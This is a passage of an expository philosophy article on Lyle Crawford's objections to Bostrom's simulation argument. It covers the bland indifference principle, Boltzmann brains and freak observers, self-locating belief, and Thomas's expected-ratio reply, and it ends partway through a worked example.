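# Lyle Crawford's freak-observer objection to the simulation argument

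## Bostrom's argument and the step from numbers to belief

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we and the universe we observe are a computer simulation run by technologically advanced beings. Much of the philosophical discussion of it goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which argued from estimates of future computing power that at least one of three possibilities is true, one being that we almost certainly live in a simulation. Lyle Crawford's *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument* (2013) raised two objections. Both concern the step from how many people of some kind exist to a belief about whether I am one of them.

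### Counting simulants

A simulant is a conscious person inside a computer simulation. Simulants can exist only if consciousness does not require biological tissue. Bostrom assumes a modest version of this claim, that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the computational processes of a human brain in enough detail, say down to single synapses. He then estimates how many simulants a very advanced civilisation could create. Simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on principles that engineers already understand, would perform about 10^42 operations a second. Even at the top of the range, one such machine could run a million ancestor-simulations every second. Simulating the surroundings adds little computation, because the simulators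 need to fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks.

Bostrom calls a civilisation "posthuman" once it has acquired most of the technology that known physical law and available resources allow. His count uses four quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that survive to become posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that have an interest in running ancestor-simulations and the resources to do it.
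- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.
- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who are simulants.

Bostrom gives the formula for f_sim without much explanation. David Chalmers, in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, spells out the likely reasoning. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each civilisation contributes H people who are not simulants. It also contributes, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I × H simulants, since every ancestor-simulation repeats the whole population. Divide the simulants by the total and H cancels:

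f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

If one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, one in ten of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, the product f_P f_I N_I is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. There are ten thousand simulants for every person outside a simulation, and f_sim is 10,000/10,001, about 0.9999. If both fractions are instead one in a thousand, the product drops to 1 and f_sim to 0.5, so simulants still make up half of all observers even though only one civilisation in a million simulates anybody. For f_sim to fall to about one per cent with N_I still at a million, both fractions would have to be one in ten thousand.

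N_I could be far larger than a million, given the computing power involved. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

1. f_P ≈ 0. Almost no human-level civilisation becomes posthuman.
2. f_I ≈ 0. Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. f_sim ≈ 1. Almost all observers with human-type experiences are simulants.

Chalmers lists several weaknesses in the count, some of them minor. For instance, many simulations would probably cover only part of a population, which arguably shifts the figures by a couple of orders of magnitude without changing the result. He takes another weakness more seriously. A posthuman civilisation might also produce great numbers of people with human-type experiences outside any simulation, perhaps by re-enacting history with biological organisms on other planets, or by building robots. Bostrom needs simulants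 to outnumber these people too, but the formula leaves them out. Chalmers thinks considerations about physical resources make it reasonable to assume that simulants would outnumber them, but this remains an assumption.

The fraction also has no defined value if the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many people of both kinds. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, suggests measuring densities instead, by finding the value that the fraction inside a sphere approaches as the sphere grows. Crawford objects to the later step from numbers to belief.

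### From a fraction to a belief about oneself

The number f_sim describes the world. A person could know its exact value, and every other fact about what the world is like, and still not know whether they are a simulant. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is within a world, rather than what the world is like.

Chalmers retells a case devised by the philosopher Adam Elga that isolates this kind of belief. Dr. Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. The Earth's defenders make ten exact duplicates of him, each with the same experiences as the original, and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. Dr. Evil now knows that there are one original and ten copies, but not which of the eleven he is. If he divides his confidence evenly among them, he will think it ten times as likely that he is a copy as that he is the original,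 and he won't press the button. Chalmers notes that many philosophers reject this reasoning and hold that the original has reason to believe he is the original.

Bostrom proposes a rule of the same even-handed sort for simulants, which he calls the bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Cr stands for credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. SIM is the hypothesis that I am a simulant, and the vertical bar means "given that". If my only evidence is that a fraction x of observers with experiences like mine are simulants, my credence that I am a simulant should be x. Dr. Evil's duplicates share all his experiences, but Bostrom wants the rule to cover also minds that lead quite different lives and are alike only in being typically human.

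Bostrom supports the wider version with an analogy to junk DNA, the stretches of the genome that have no known effect. Suppose that 60 per cent of people (Bostrom says x per cent) carry a certain sequence S in their junk DNA, and that S has no known correlation with anything observable. Someone who has never had a DNA test should have a credence of 0.6 that they carry S. Carriers and non-carriers have different minds and experiences, but nobody knows of any link between those differences and S. Bostrom holds that being a simulant is like carrying S, "assuming only that we have no information" with which to predict differences between simulated and original experience.

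That proviso matters because if S turned out to correlate with red hair, people could look in a mirror, and the population figure would no longer settle what they should believe. Jonathan Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, attacks the analogy on this point, arguing that we may have evidence about our own bodies that bears on whether we are simulated.

Bostrom has two shorter arguments for the principle. The first is that if nearly everybody is a simulant, nearly everybody wins if they all bet on being simulants and loses if they all bet against it. This measures how a betting policy does across everyone, and a person who thinks they have special grounds for placing themselves in the minority may not accept that measure. In the second, Bostrom imagines f_sim rising through 98, 99 and 99.9 per cent towards 100. At 100 per cent I can deduce that I am a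 simulant, so my credence ought to approach certainty as f_sim rises. That seems plausible, but it constrains credence only near the top of the scale, and plenty of rules other than "match the fraction" would also give a credence of 1 at 100 per cent.

The bland principle applies only to the question of which observer I am within a world, and does not help determine which of several possible worlds is actual. Bostrom also distinguishes it from the doomsday argument, which concerns how soon humanity will end. That argument requires me to treat myself as a random draw from all the people who will ever live, although I know that I live in the early twenty-first century. The bland principle applies only when I have no information about which group I belong to.

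People reason this way in ordinary life. Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, gives the example of a smoker who learns that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer and knows nothing else very relevant. The smoker should put their own chance at about 1/15. Smokers are the reference class here, the group I place myself in when I turn a fraction into a credence about myself. When the question is whether I am a simulant, the reference class is observers with human-type experiences.

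### The disjunction and the hypothesis

Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three alternatives is true: civilisations nearly always die out before they can run simulations of people like us, they nearly always lose interest in running them, or we are living in a simulation. He says in the FAQ that a person could accept the argument and reject the third alternative, the simulation hypothesis, by believing one of the first two. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a figure, partly because a number could convey a false sense of precision. He sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three, so he thinks it sensible to give each a non-negligible probability. He closes the journal version of his 2003 paper, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, by advising readers to divide their credence roughly evenly among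 them, which would put the hypothesis at about one third.

Others have used the same ideas to argue for the simulation hypothesis itself. Thomas calls this "the classic argument", adds that Bostrom does not endorse it, and lists Crawford among its critics. In his reconstruction, the argument starts from the premise that the great majority of people with experiences like ours are simulants. If I knew nothing else, it would be extremely likely that I am one. Nothing else I know counts strongly against this, so I am very probably a simulant. The opening premise amounts to f_sim ≈ 1, which Bostrom treats as only one of three possibilities.

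Crawford objects to an argument of this second kind. He describes the simulation argument, "as I reconstruct it", as an argument for the simulation hypothesis with moderately plausible premises. Someone could therefore accept everything Crawford says and reply that Bostrom never made so strong a claim.

That reply is too quick, because Bostrom's argument also relies on the indifference principle. He states his third alternative in two ways. The version next to the formula, f_sim ≈ 1, is a claim about a population, while the version in the paper's abstract, "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", is a claim about us. He needs the bland indifference principle to get from the first claim to the second. Chalmers points out that even with the principle, the disjunction in the abstract does not strictly follow. It follows only that we should be highly confident that either civilisations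 hardly ever simulate people or we are simulants. This corrects the wording, but the argument still depends on the principle just as much.

Birch puts numbers on the step. Say my credence is 0.7 that either almost no civilisation becomes posthuman or almost none of the posthuman ones is interested. If the three alternatives cover all the cases, I must give at least 0.3 to the remaining one, that almost all observers like me are simulants. By the indifference principle, my credence in being a simulant, given that remaining alternative, should be close to 1. Multiplying the two,

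Cr(SIM) ≥ Cr(SIM | f_sim ≈ 1) × (1 − 0.7) ≈ 1 × 0.3 = 0.3

So I cannot dismiss the hypothesis unless I am nearly certain that civilisations die out or lose interest in running simulations. If we drop the principle and allow that a person could reasonably have a credence of only 0.01 in being a simulant, even after learning that almost everyone like them is one, the same calculation gives a minimum credence of 0.003. The argument for the simulation hypothesis involves the same multiplication, but the result is higher because more credence is placed on f_sim ≈ 1. Without the principle, Bostrom would still have an interesting result about civilisations and how they use their computers, but it would give nobody a reason to change their beliefs about themselves.

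### Freak observers

Freak observers, like simulants, might outnumber ordinary people. Crawford uses the term for conscious beings that form spontaneously in quantum or thermodynamic fluctuations, without the usual history of evolution and growth. The standard example is the Boltzmann brain, which *Realism about the external world* describes as matter that randomly comes together for a moment in the exact configuration of a human brain, complete with false memories.

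The memories are false because nothing connects them to earlier events. As Sean Carroll (2017) explains in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, a photograph of a party would not imply that the party had happened if the photograph had assembled itself by chance.

Crawford uses "freak observers" for both the thermal and the quantum kind. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) calls all freak observers "Boltzmann brains", while *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (2025) uses "Boltzmann brains" only for the thermal kind and "freak observers" only for the quantum kind.

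The name "Boltzmann brain" comes from Ludwig Boltzmann, a nineteenth-century physicist who suggested that our orderly region of the universe might be a chance departure from overall disorder. Large departures of that kind are exponentially rarer than small ones. A single brain in empty space is a far smaller departure than a planet with a living species on it, so if observers arise by chance at all, nearly all of them should be single brains of this kind.

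Some cosmological theories predict enormous numbers of freak observers because they allow so much time for chance events. Astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and the simplest explanation is that empty space has a constant energy. Oliver Janssen (2026) writes in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* that, on this account, the stars burn out, the black holes evaporate and space becomes empty, but its temperature stays slightly above absolute zero. Given enough time, that remaining heat will produce anything by chance, including brains.

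In a rough example, Carroll puts the rate at which Boltzmann brains form at about e^(−10^66), a number so small that the choice of units makes no difference. The expected number of Boltzmann brains is then practically zero in a universe that lasts only about as long as ours has so far, but about e^(10^122) in one that lasts e^(10^122) seconds. He puts the number of ordinary observers in either universe between 10^11 and 10^124. He sets the upper figure that high partly to allow for conscious observers in computer simulations, but Boltzmann brains still vastly outnumber ordinary observers in the long-lived universe.

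Whether our universe is like that is disputed. Empty space might decay into another state before many brains could form. Carroll and two colleagues have also argued that nothing happens in truly empty space that could assemble a brain, though Carroll admits this conclusion is controversial.

First, Crawford objects that an argument with the same structure as the one for the simulation hypothesis leads to the conflicting conclusion that I am a freak observer. Second, he objects that evidence that simulants or freak observers exist is no reason to think I am one.

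## The first objection: the same reasoning makes me a freak observer

In *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, Pittard lists Crawford among several writers who give what Pittard calls the traditional argument for Boltzmann-brain scepticism. The argument is roughly that science supports the claim that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that anyone who accepts this claim should think they are probably a Boltzmann brain, and so should not trust their senses or memory. The table below compares the core of this argument with the argument for the simulation hypothesis. The wording of the premises is a reconstruction.

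| | Simulants | Freak observers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Given what we know about computers, simulants probably make up almost all observers with experiences like mine. | Given what we know about cosmology, freak observers probably make up almost all observers with experiences like mine. |
| Indifference | If so, I am probably a simulant. | If so, I am probably a freak observer. |
| Conclusion | I am probably a simulant. | I am probably a freak observer. |

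The conclusions conflict because a freak observer forms by chance, while the simulation hypothesis requires advanced beings who run the computer.

### A three-way example

Suppose the universe contains 1 ordinary observer, 1,000 simulants and 1,000,000,000 freak observers, all with experiences like mine. Somebody who overlooks the freak observers will calculate

Cr(SIM) = 1,000 / 1,001 ≈ 0.999

Somebody who includes them will calculate

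Cr(SIM) = 1,000 / 1,000,001,001 ≈ 0.000001

So my credence that I am a simulant falls from near certainty to about one in a million, and I become nearly certain that I am a freak observer.

These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is tiny by cosmological standards. Carroll's long-lived universe contains about e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains. Nearly all of them would have experiences nothing like mine, but even if only one in e^(10^20) resembled me, there would still be e^(10^122 − 10^20) of them, and subtracting 10^20 barely changes the exponent. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that in many simple models, Boltzmann brains make most of the observations that are exactly like ours.

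Freak observers also cause trouble for Bostrom's three-part disjunction. His formula for f_sim leaves them out, just as it leaves out the robots that Chalmers worried about. Let B be the number of freak observers with human-type experiences for every ordinary person. The formula should then read

f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1 + B)

If f_P f_I N_I is 1,000 and B is a billion, f_sim is about one in a million, even if many civilisations survive and run simulations. In that case, none of Bostrom's three alternatives would be true.

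Hardly anyone will accept that they are a freak observer. So either the indifference step is unsound, in which case the simulation argument fails, or its defenders need a reason to exclude freak observers from it. Ordinary doubt about the cosmology isn't enough. If I give even odds to a universe with the numbers above and to one with no freak observers, then by the same reasoning I should have a credence of about 0.5 that I am a freak observer. To lower that to one in a thousand, I would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that freak observers do not dominate.

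### Leaving freak observers out of the reference class

Thomas is willing not to count freak observers as people, and his conclusion compares only simulant people with non-simulant people. In the example, the odds that I am a simulant rather than an ordinary observer are 1,000 to 1 however many freak observers exist. But those odds are compatible with a credence of one in a million that I am a simulant. Thomas accepts this. He grants that I may not be certain of being a person, and he sets aside whether I am more likely to be a simulant or a freak observer.

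That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, but it doesn't answer Crawford. Thomas lets the person making the argument stipulate the reference class, provided I have little relevant evidence beyond my membership of it. To conclude from his comparison that I am probably a simulant, I would need separate grounds for thinking that I am a person in his sense.

One possible ground is that freak observers are not conscious. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, mentions the idea that consciousness requires an appropriate evolutionary past. Defenders of the simulation argument will find this hard to use, since simulants did not evolve in the ordinary way either. Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumption that a detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious can hardly deny that an actual brain has experiences if it matches mine neuron for neuron and runs the same processes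 for a few seconds. Elga also mentions the view that my evidence includes the phones and tables around me, which would rule out my being a Boltzmann brain and arguably my being a simulant too.

### Different empirical support

In his FAQ, Bostrom considers whether other arguments could take the same form as his. One example is a "terraformation argument", whose third alternative is that we live on a planet that an advanced civilisation made habitable and seeded with life. He points out that this argument needs several doubtful assumptions, such as that civilisations cannot detect whether somebody terraformed their planet. Civilisations can also tell roughly how old the universe is, which limits how many terraformers could have come before them. He concludes that such arguments "each have to be evaluated on their merits".

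Crawford considers the terraformation argument compatible with the simulation argument, so it poses no threat. The freak-observer argument conflicts with the simulation hypothesis, and its empirical premise is not obviously weaker than the simulation argument's. The number of simulants depends on what unknown civilisations will choose to do, while the number of freak observers depends on physics. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, cite Carroll's judgement that the current best-fit cosmological model arguably produces large numbers of Boltzmann brains, but add that future evidence may well rule it out.

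Measuring densities in an infinite universe, as Bostrom suggests, does not help either. He thinks we need such a measure regardless of the simulation argument, because in a big enough universe every possible human observation is made by someone. But if the universe did not expand, and his growing sphere covered time as well as space, the number of ordinary observers in a sphere of radius R would grow roughly as R^3, because they exist only while the stars shine. The number of freak observers would grow as R^4, because they form everywhere at a constant rate forever. However low that rate, the fraction of observers who are freaks would approach 1. The expansion of real space complicates the calculation, but measuring densities clearly does not exclude freak observers automatically.

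In the same FAQ, Bostrom discusses brains in vats, the old philosophical example of brains that scientists keep alive and feed with false experiences. He says that even if our infinite universe contains a few of these, we have no ground for serious doubt so long as their proportion is small enough and we lack specific evidence that we are among them. This is sensible, but the reassurance depends on the proportion. If brains in vats outnumbered brains in skulls by a million to one, the bland indifference principle would imply that I am almost certainly in a vat. A Boltzmann brain is in much the same position as a brain in a vat, though nobody keeps it alive, and on some cosmological theories Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

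### Does the freak-observer argument undermine itself?

Carroll rejects theories on which Boltzmann brains dominate because they are cognitively unstable. In a phrase that Page quotes, such theories "cannot simultaneously be true and justifiably believed". My reason for believing that I am a Boltzmann brain would be what I remember reading about cosmology. But if I am one, chance produced those memories, so they are no guide to cosmology. Elga compares this to believing that it is 8:17 because a clock reads 8:17, after learning that the clock is broken and displays a random time. The opposite belief looks unstable too. If I am an ordinary human, I can trust the cosmology, which together with indifference implies that I am probably a Boltzmann brain.

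This would save the simulation argument only if that argument were stable. According to Thomas, Crawford thinks it is not, and accuses it of "epistemic instability", meaning that accepting the belief removes the evidence for it. If I am a simulant, the computers I know about may tell me little about the computer that runs me. Bostrom replies that if I am in a simulation, his third alternative is true, and if I am not, my evidence about computers is sound and his reasoning holds. A defender of the freak-observer argument can give the same kind of reply. If I am a freak observer, the conclusion is already true, and if I am not, my evidence about cosmology is sound and shows that freak observers dominate.

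Instability also doesn't tell us which premise to give up. Carroll gives up the cosmology. Wolfgang Schwarz, in a 2026 blog post that shares its title with Bostrom's paper, *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, gives up indifference. What we know from physics includes the fact that we live on a planet, which is false if I am a Boltzmann brain, so

P(Physics | Boltzmann) = 0

Indifference, however, makes P(Boltzmann | Physics) high. Both can hold only if Physics has a negligible probability. Schwarz would rather keep the physics, and he rejects indifference in the simulation argument for the same reason.

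Crawford concedes one difference between simulants and Boltzmann brains. Chalmers holds that trees and tables are real even inside a simulation. If he is right, a simulant's discoveries about what exists could be fairly reliable, and the simulation argument might not undermine itself. A Boltzmann brain's apparent discoveries are random even if Chalmers is right.

Elga thinks that the instability is an illusion in any case. He imagines that I take a pill from a bottle that I am fairly sure contains aspirin. I then look at the label, which reads "Labelscramble" and describes a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If I took Labelscramble, I can't trust my reading of the label, which seems to be my only reason for thinking that I took it. Elga shows that what I should believe depends on the details:

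- In Version 1, I was certain beforehand that the bottle was accurately labelled and that my eyesight was perfect unless I had taken Labelscramble. I could then see this label only if I had taken the drug, so I should be certain that I did.
- In Version 2, I began with many suspicious possibilities, such as other hallucinogens, failing eyes or a bottle with a random label. Each was about equally likely, and each was about equally likely to make me see this label. I should now be confident that something is wrong, but give each explanation only a small share of my credence.
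- In Version 3, a randomly labelled bottle always carries the name of a real drug, while Labelscramble produces 100 random characters. Even with only 26 letters and a space there are about 10^143 such strings, nearly all of them gibberish. A readable label is almost decisive evidence that I did not take Labelscramble.

None of the versions is unstable. In Version 1, the label gives me good reason to distrust my eyes because it was much more likely to appear if they were unreliable. That reason does not depend on my ability to read labels.

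Elga then applies this to Boltzmann brains. If my experiences are far more likely in a small universe with no Boltzmann brains than for a Boltzmann brain in a large one, I should conclude that the universe is small, as in Version 3. If the evidence for a large universe is so strong that this no longer holds, I also have to consider rival explanations, as in Version 2: I might be insane, the victim of a conspiracy, or a brain in a vat. I should believe that I am a Boltzmann brain only if that explains my evidence vastly better than any of these, which Elga finds implausible. His model assumes a contested rule for updating beliefs about who I am, but it is enough to show that calling the freak-observer argument self-undermining does not refute it.

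Pittard takes the possibility of Version 2 seriously. He thinks that if the evidence for vast numbers of Boltzmann brains came to look as strong as the evidence for many galaxies, I might have to suspect that I was being deceived, perhaps by a very realistic dream or a computer simulation. He gives such explanations, taken together, much more credence than the hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain. So evidence for freak observers could make it more likely that I am in a simulation, even though the reasoning doesn't involve counting simulants. Pittard concedes that the present evidence is too weak to give me much reason to suspect deception.

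According to Pittard, Avni argues in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle* (2022) that someone who remembers strong evidence for such a cosmology should think they are probably a Boltzmann brain, even though this belief defeats the evidence. Pittard replies that Avni overlooks the possibility that an ordinary human's apparent memories of the science are misleading.

### Ordered experience

A brain that forms at random could have any experience, and most possible experiences are a jumble, but mine are orderly. Page argues that we can therefore use ordinary Bayesian reasoning to reject Boltzmann brains, without appealing to instability.

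Suppose that there are 1,000 possible ordered observations and 1,000,000 disordered ones. On a theory with only ordinary observers, who have only ordered observations, the probability of the particular observation I make is 1/1,000. On a theory where Boltzmann brains swamp everyone else and spread evenly over all the possible observations, it is about 1/1,001,000. My observation favours the first theory by a factor of 1,001, or in general

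1 + N_D / N_O

where N_D and N_O are the numbers of possible disordered and ordered observations. Even if I started out thinking the Boltzmann-brain theory 100 times more probable, perhaps because it is simpler, I should end up thinking it about ten times less probable. Page expects the real factor to be so large that it would outweigh any reasonable preference for the simpler theory.

This is a reason to reject the cosmology, but Page agrees that someone who accepts it should think they are very probably a Boltzmann brain. In the three-way example, all billion freak observers have experiences like mine, so the orderliness of my experience doesn't distinguish me from them. Carroll says the real problem is observers like these, who are locally identical to ordinary ones and whom physicists cannot dismiss by choosing a convenient probability distribution.

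Dogramaci and Schoenfield apply the same observation directly to the question of who I am. Write BB for "I am a Boltzmann brain", OO for "I am an ordinary observer" and E for my evidence. Then

Pr(BB | E) / Pr(OO | E) = Pr(BB) / Pr(OO) × Pr(E | BB) / Pr(E | OO)

Suppose the odds that I am a Boltzmann brain start at 1 to 100. To make them even, my evidence would have to be 100 times more likely if I were a Boltzmann brain than if I were an ordinary observer. It is less likely, because a Boltzmann brain could have any of my experiences but also countless incoherent ones. So my evidence lowers the odds that I am a Boltzmann brain, even if it also shows that such brains are everywhere.

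They allow that evidence may support the more specific hypothesis that I am a Boltzmann brain with coherent experiences, even if it does not support the general claim that I am a Boltzmann brain. Similarly, learning that a card drawn from a pack is red doubles the chance that it is the ace of hearts but leaves the chance that it is an ace unchanged.

This answer keeps the cosmology but gives up indifference, because it lets me believe that most observers with my exact experiences are Boltzmann brains and still be confident that I am not one. It doesn't help a defender of the simulation argument, which relies on indifference. Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that indifference has the absurd consequence that no evidence could make me more than 50 per cent confident that most observers with my evidence are Boltzmann brains, even if I assumed that I was a reliable observer. Pittard objects that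 they wrongly assume this hypothesis must remain improbable even if I suppose that I am a Boltzmann brain. Suppose I remember 100 fair coins all landing tails. Reliable observers almost never see that, so randomly formed brains could make up most of those who remember it even if they are rare overall. If Pittard is right, this argument does not refute indifference, and Crawford's dilemma remains.

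Page's argument is more promising, because it may not count against theories with many simulants. Simulators who want to recreate their ancestors would give them orderly human lives, so my experiences might be about as likely for a simulant as for an ordinary person. If so, a theory with many simulants would not lose credibility as a theory with many Boltzmann brains does. This is an inference, since Page and the other writers on ordered experience do not apply their point to simulants in this way.

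Schwarz suspects that "most" programs that simulate a subject would produce poorer, more chaotic experiences than his. When somebody objects that the simulators would want rich and coherent experiences, he asks why we should assume that, or even that there are any simulators, since random fluctuations might have produced the computers. This is a fair challenge to the bare idea that we live in a program. It is weaker against Bostrom, who counts ancestor-simulations, which civilisations run on purpose. Even so, the defence depends on what the simulators want.

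### Carroll's impoverished worlds

In *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, Carroll (2016) also turns the simulation argument's reasoning against itself, though he doesn't mention freak observers. He credits the starting point to a young audience member at a conference. Simulated civilisations can run simulations of their own, but each level has less computing power than the one above, and the bottom level can run none. If every civilisation that can run simulations runs many, most observers live at the bottom. Thomas gives an example in which the ground-level world runs 100 simulated worlds and each of those runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. So if we are typical observers, we probably live in a world that cannot simulate civilisations, although the argument began from the premise that simulating them is easy. Carroll mainly blames the assumption that we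 are typical. He thinks it is almost wholly unjustified when observers differ greatly and we know something about our own situation.

Chalmers answers in the *Online Appendices for Reality+* that only observers with experiences like ours count. We seem to live in a rich world, and most observers with experiences like ours do too, no matter how many other observers live in poor ones. He compares Carroll's argument to an argument that ants cannot be conscious because, if they were, we should expect to be ants. Both arguments assume that we should expect to be typical of all conscious beings, and Chalmers says the simulation argument does not need that assumption.

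This reply does not answer Crawford's objection, at least as reconstructed here, because his freak observers do have experiences like ours. It also makes Page's defence harder to use. Page considers a cosmology less likely if it makes orderly experience rare among all observations, including those of observers quite unlike me. The ant argument uses the same kind of reasoning, so someone who rejects that reasoning when answering Carroll can't rely on it to answer Crawford.

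Bostrom may be able to answer both, though he does not make this argument himself. In *Anthropic Bias* he defends a much stronger principle than bland indifference, and Elga uses a rule similar to one from that book in his treatment of Boltzmann brains. Bostrom also accepts that most civilisations may be simulated and never run simulations themselves, perhaps because the simulators step in once a civilisation begins to use too much computing power. Until then, its people could see just what we see. Typicality would then count heavily against freak observers and hardly at all against simulants. But the simulation argument would need a controversial principle about which universe we should expect to find ourselves in, when Bostrom presented it as needing only a modest rule about who we are within one.

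## The second objection: that simulants exist is no reason to think I am one

Crawford's second objection rejects the reasoning that his first objection borrowed, about both simulants and freak observers. He writes in his abstract that evidence for the existence of simulants or freak observers "is not a reason to think that I am one of them". If he is right, I can accept a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains without worrying that I am one.

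Thomas reports a more specific point from page 262 of the article, that finding lots of simulations, real or apparent, would hardly make it likely that I am living in one of them. This could rest on the thought that I can tell I am not one of the simulants I have found, or on the thought that my evidence concerns only my own world, when the question is what lies outside it. The distinction is a reconstruction, but it matters because the two thoughts succeed against different arguments.

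### Simulants I have found or made

Suppose I have just created a trillion simulants. I know that I am not one of them, because I cannot have created myself. They outnumber me by a trillion to one, but that doesn't change my credence that I am a simulant. The bland indifference principle doesn't apply here, because I can tell myself apart from them.

In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers uses this kind of case to separate two versions of the simulation argument. The first-person version starts from the claim that we will create many simulants unless something prevents it. If we do, most humanlike beings will be simulants, and if most are, we probably are too. The impersonal version applies the same reasoning to humanlike beings anywhere. Chalmers finds hints of both in Bostrom, whose closing remarks concern what our own descendants will do, while his formula for f_sim covers all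 civilisations.

Crawford's point about finding simulations is a problem for the first-person version. If we cannot be any of the simulants we create, it is hard to see how their existence could make it more likely that we are simulants. The impersonal version needs only a small change. Chalmers suggests excluding from the reference class any simulants that we create, directly or indirectly, and asking whether most of the remaining humanlike beings are simulants. But if we are the only civilisation that ever arises naturally, every simulant will be our own creation, so none of them will count. The impersonal argument therefore needs other civilisations, or at least a serious chance of them.

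A second case shows that Crawford's specific point, that I am not one of certain simulants, is narrower than the claim in his abstract, that I have no reason to think I am one at all. I press a red button, which creates a trillion simulants who each experience pressing a green one. I see red, so I am not one of them. But Chalmers adds that, for all I know, an unsimulated person once pressed a green button and created a trillion simulants who see red. I have no prior reason to associate red with being unsimulated, so I might reasonably become confident that I am a simulant, though not one of those I made.

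Exact duplicates, like Dr. Evil's, are the hardest case for Crawford. In the original version, from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), there is only one duplicate, so Dr. Evil should have a credence of one half that he is the duplicate. Elga distinguishes this doubt sharply from ordinary scepticism. Someone who wonders whether the whole world is a dream is unsure what the world is like, and can perhaps dismiss the idea as improbable. Dr. Evil already accepts that his world contains two such people, and only has to work out which one he is. His only reason for doubt is the news that a duplicate exists, and Crawford says such news cannot be a reason for doubt. Thomas, who otherwise agrees with Crawford about finding simulations, notes that matters may be more complicated if the simulations contain exact duplicates of me.

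Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects Elga's principle even for duplicates. He argues, among other things, that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty, because they treat a question on which I have no basis for any number as if it were a lottery with known odds. On this view, Dr. Evil doesn't have to set his credence at one half. But that isn't enough for Crawford, because if Dr. Evil was sure of his identity yesterday and has no definite credence about it today, the news has still given him a reason to doubt it.

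Anyone who concedes the case of exact duplicates will also find it difficult to dismiss simulants who are merely similar. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, imagines a scientist in a white room with a button that will create a billion simulants whose experiences exactly match the scientist's own. The simulants will face what looks like the same button, though theirs does nothing. In the scientist's place, Carlsmith would feel uneasy about being sure of not being simulated. Now suppose that the scanner has a flaw and cannot copy the random specks of light in the scientist's visual field, so each simulant sees a different pattern. On the way to the button, the scientist finds a note from a student saying that the flaw has been fixed. Carlsmith doubts that this should make much difference. Anyone who worries when the copies are perfect should also worry when they are flawed.

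### Evidence about the wrong world

The objection also depends on where my evidence comes from. To conclude that I am probably a simulant, I first need to know that simulants greatly outnumber everyone else. That depends partly on how many people live at the ground level of reality, the world that is not simulated. Thomas gives an example. Suppose I discover that the people in my world are far fewer than the simulants they create. This straightforwardly supports a high overall ratio of simulants to non-simulants only if my world is the ground level, so that the people in it are not simulants. If my world is a simulation, I have no experience of the ground level and little idea who lives there.

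Thomas sees this as the main point of Crawford's charge of "epistemic instability", and calls it "related to" Crawford's second objection in an earlier version of the paper. Birch makes a similar charge.

Carlsmith shows how awkward the problem is with some numbers. Say I am 99 per cent confident in Bostrom's claims about how much computing power advanced civilisations have, and I give a third of that confidence to being a simulant. Let the remaining 1 per cent go to being a simulant in a world where the claims are false. My credence that I am a simulant is then 0.33 + 0.01 = 0.34, so

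Cr(computing claims | I am a simulant) = 0.33 / 0.34 ≈ 0.97

On the supposition that I am simulated, I would be 97 per cent sure about the computers in a universe I have never observed.

Chalmers thinks the impersonal argument withstands this objection. He reasons that if our world can support simulations, so can any world that contains ours, and that if humans can create simulants, so can other humanlike beings. That is fair, but it establishes only that simulations are possible in the containing world. A universe that runs ours must have enough computing power for one simulation like ours. It doesn't follow that its simulants outnumber its unsimulated people, which the argument requires.

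### Thomas's reply: use the expected ratio

Thomas agrees that it is hard to see how we could get good evidence that the ratio of simulants to non-simulants is high, and he offers an argument that doesn't need such evidence. He replaces the premise that the ratio is high with one he calls high expectation: if I am not a simulant, the expected ratio is high. The expected ratio is the average of the possible ratios, each weighted by its probability.

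The "if" answers the charge of instability. If I am not a simulant, my world is the ground level, so what I know about physics and computers is evidence about that level. The word "expected" matters too, because the expected ratio can be high even when the actual ratio is unlikely to be. If there is one chance in a million that our descendants will create a billion simulated twenty-first-century people for every real one, the expected ratio is at least 1,000.

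The argument needs two more premises. The first, Calibration, is the bland indifference principle restated in odds. Given only that I belong to the reference class and that the ratio of simulants to non-simulants within it is r, the odds are r to 1 that I am a simulant. The second, Admissibility, is the premise that the rest of my evidence makes little difference to those odds or to the expected ratio supposing I am not a simulant. Thomas provisionally takes the reference class to be people living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth.

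In his worked example, there are two possibilities if I am not a simulant. With probability 0.9 the reference class contains no simulants, and with probability 0.1 it contains 100 for every non-simulant. The expected ratio is

0 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 10

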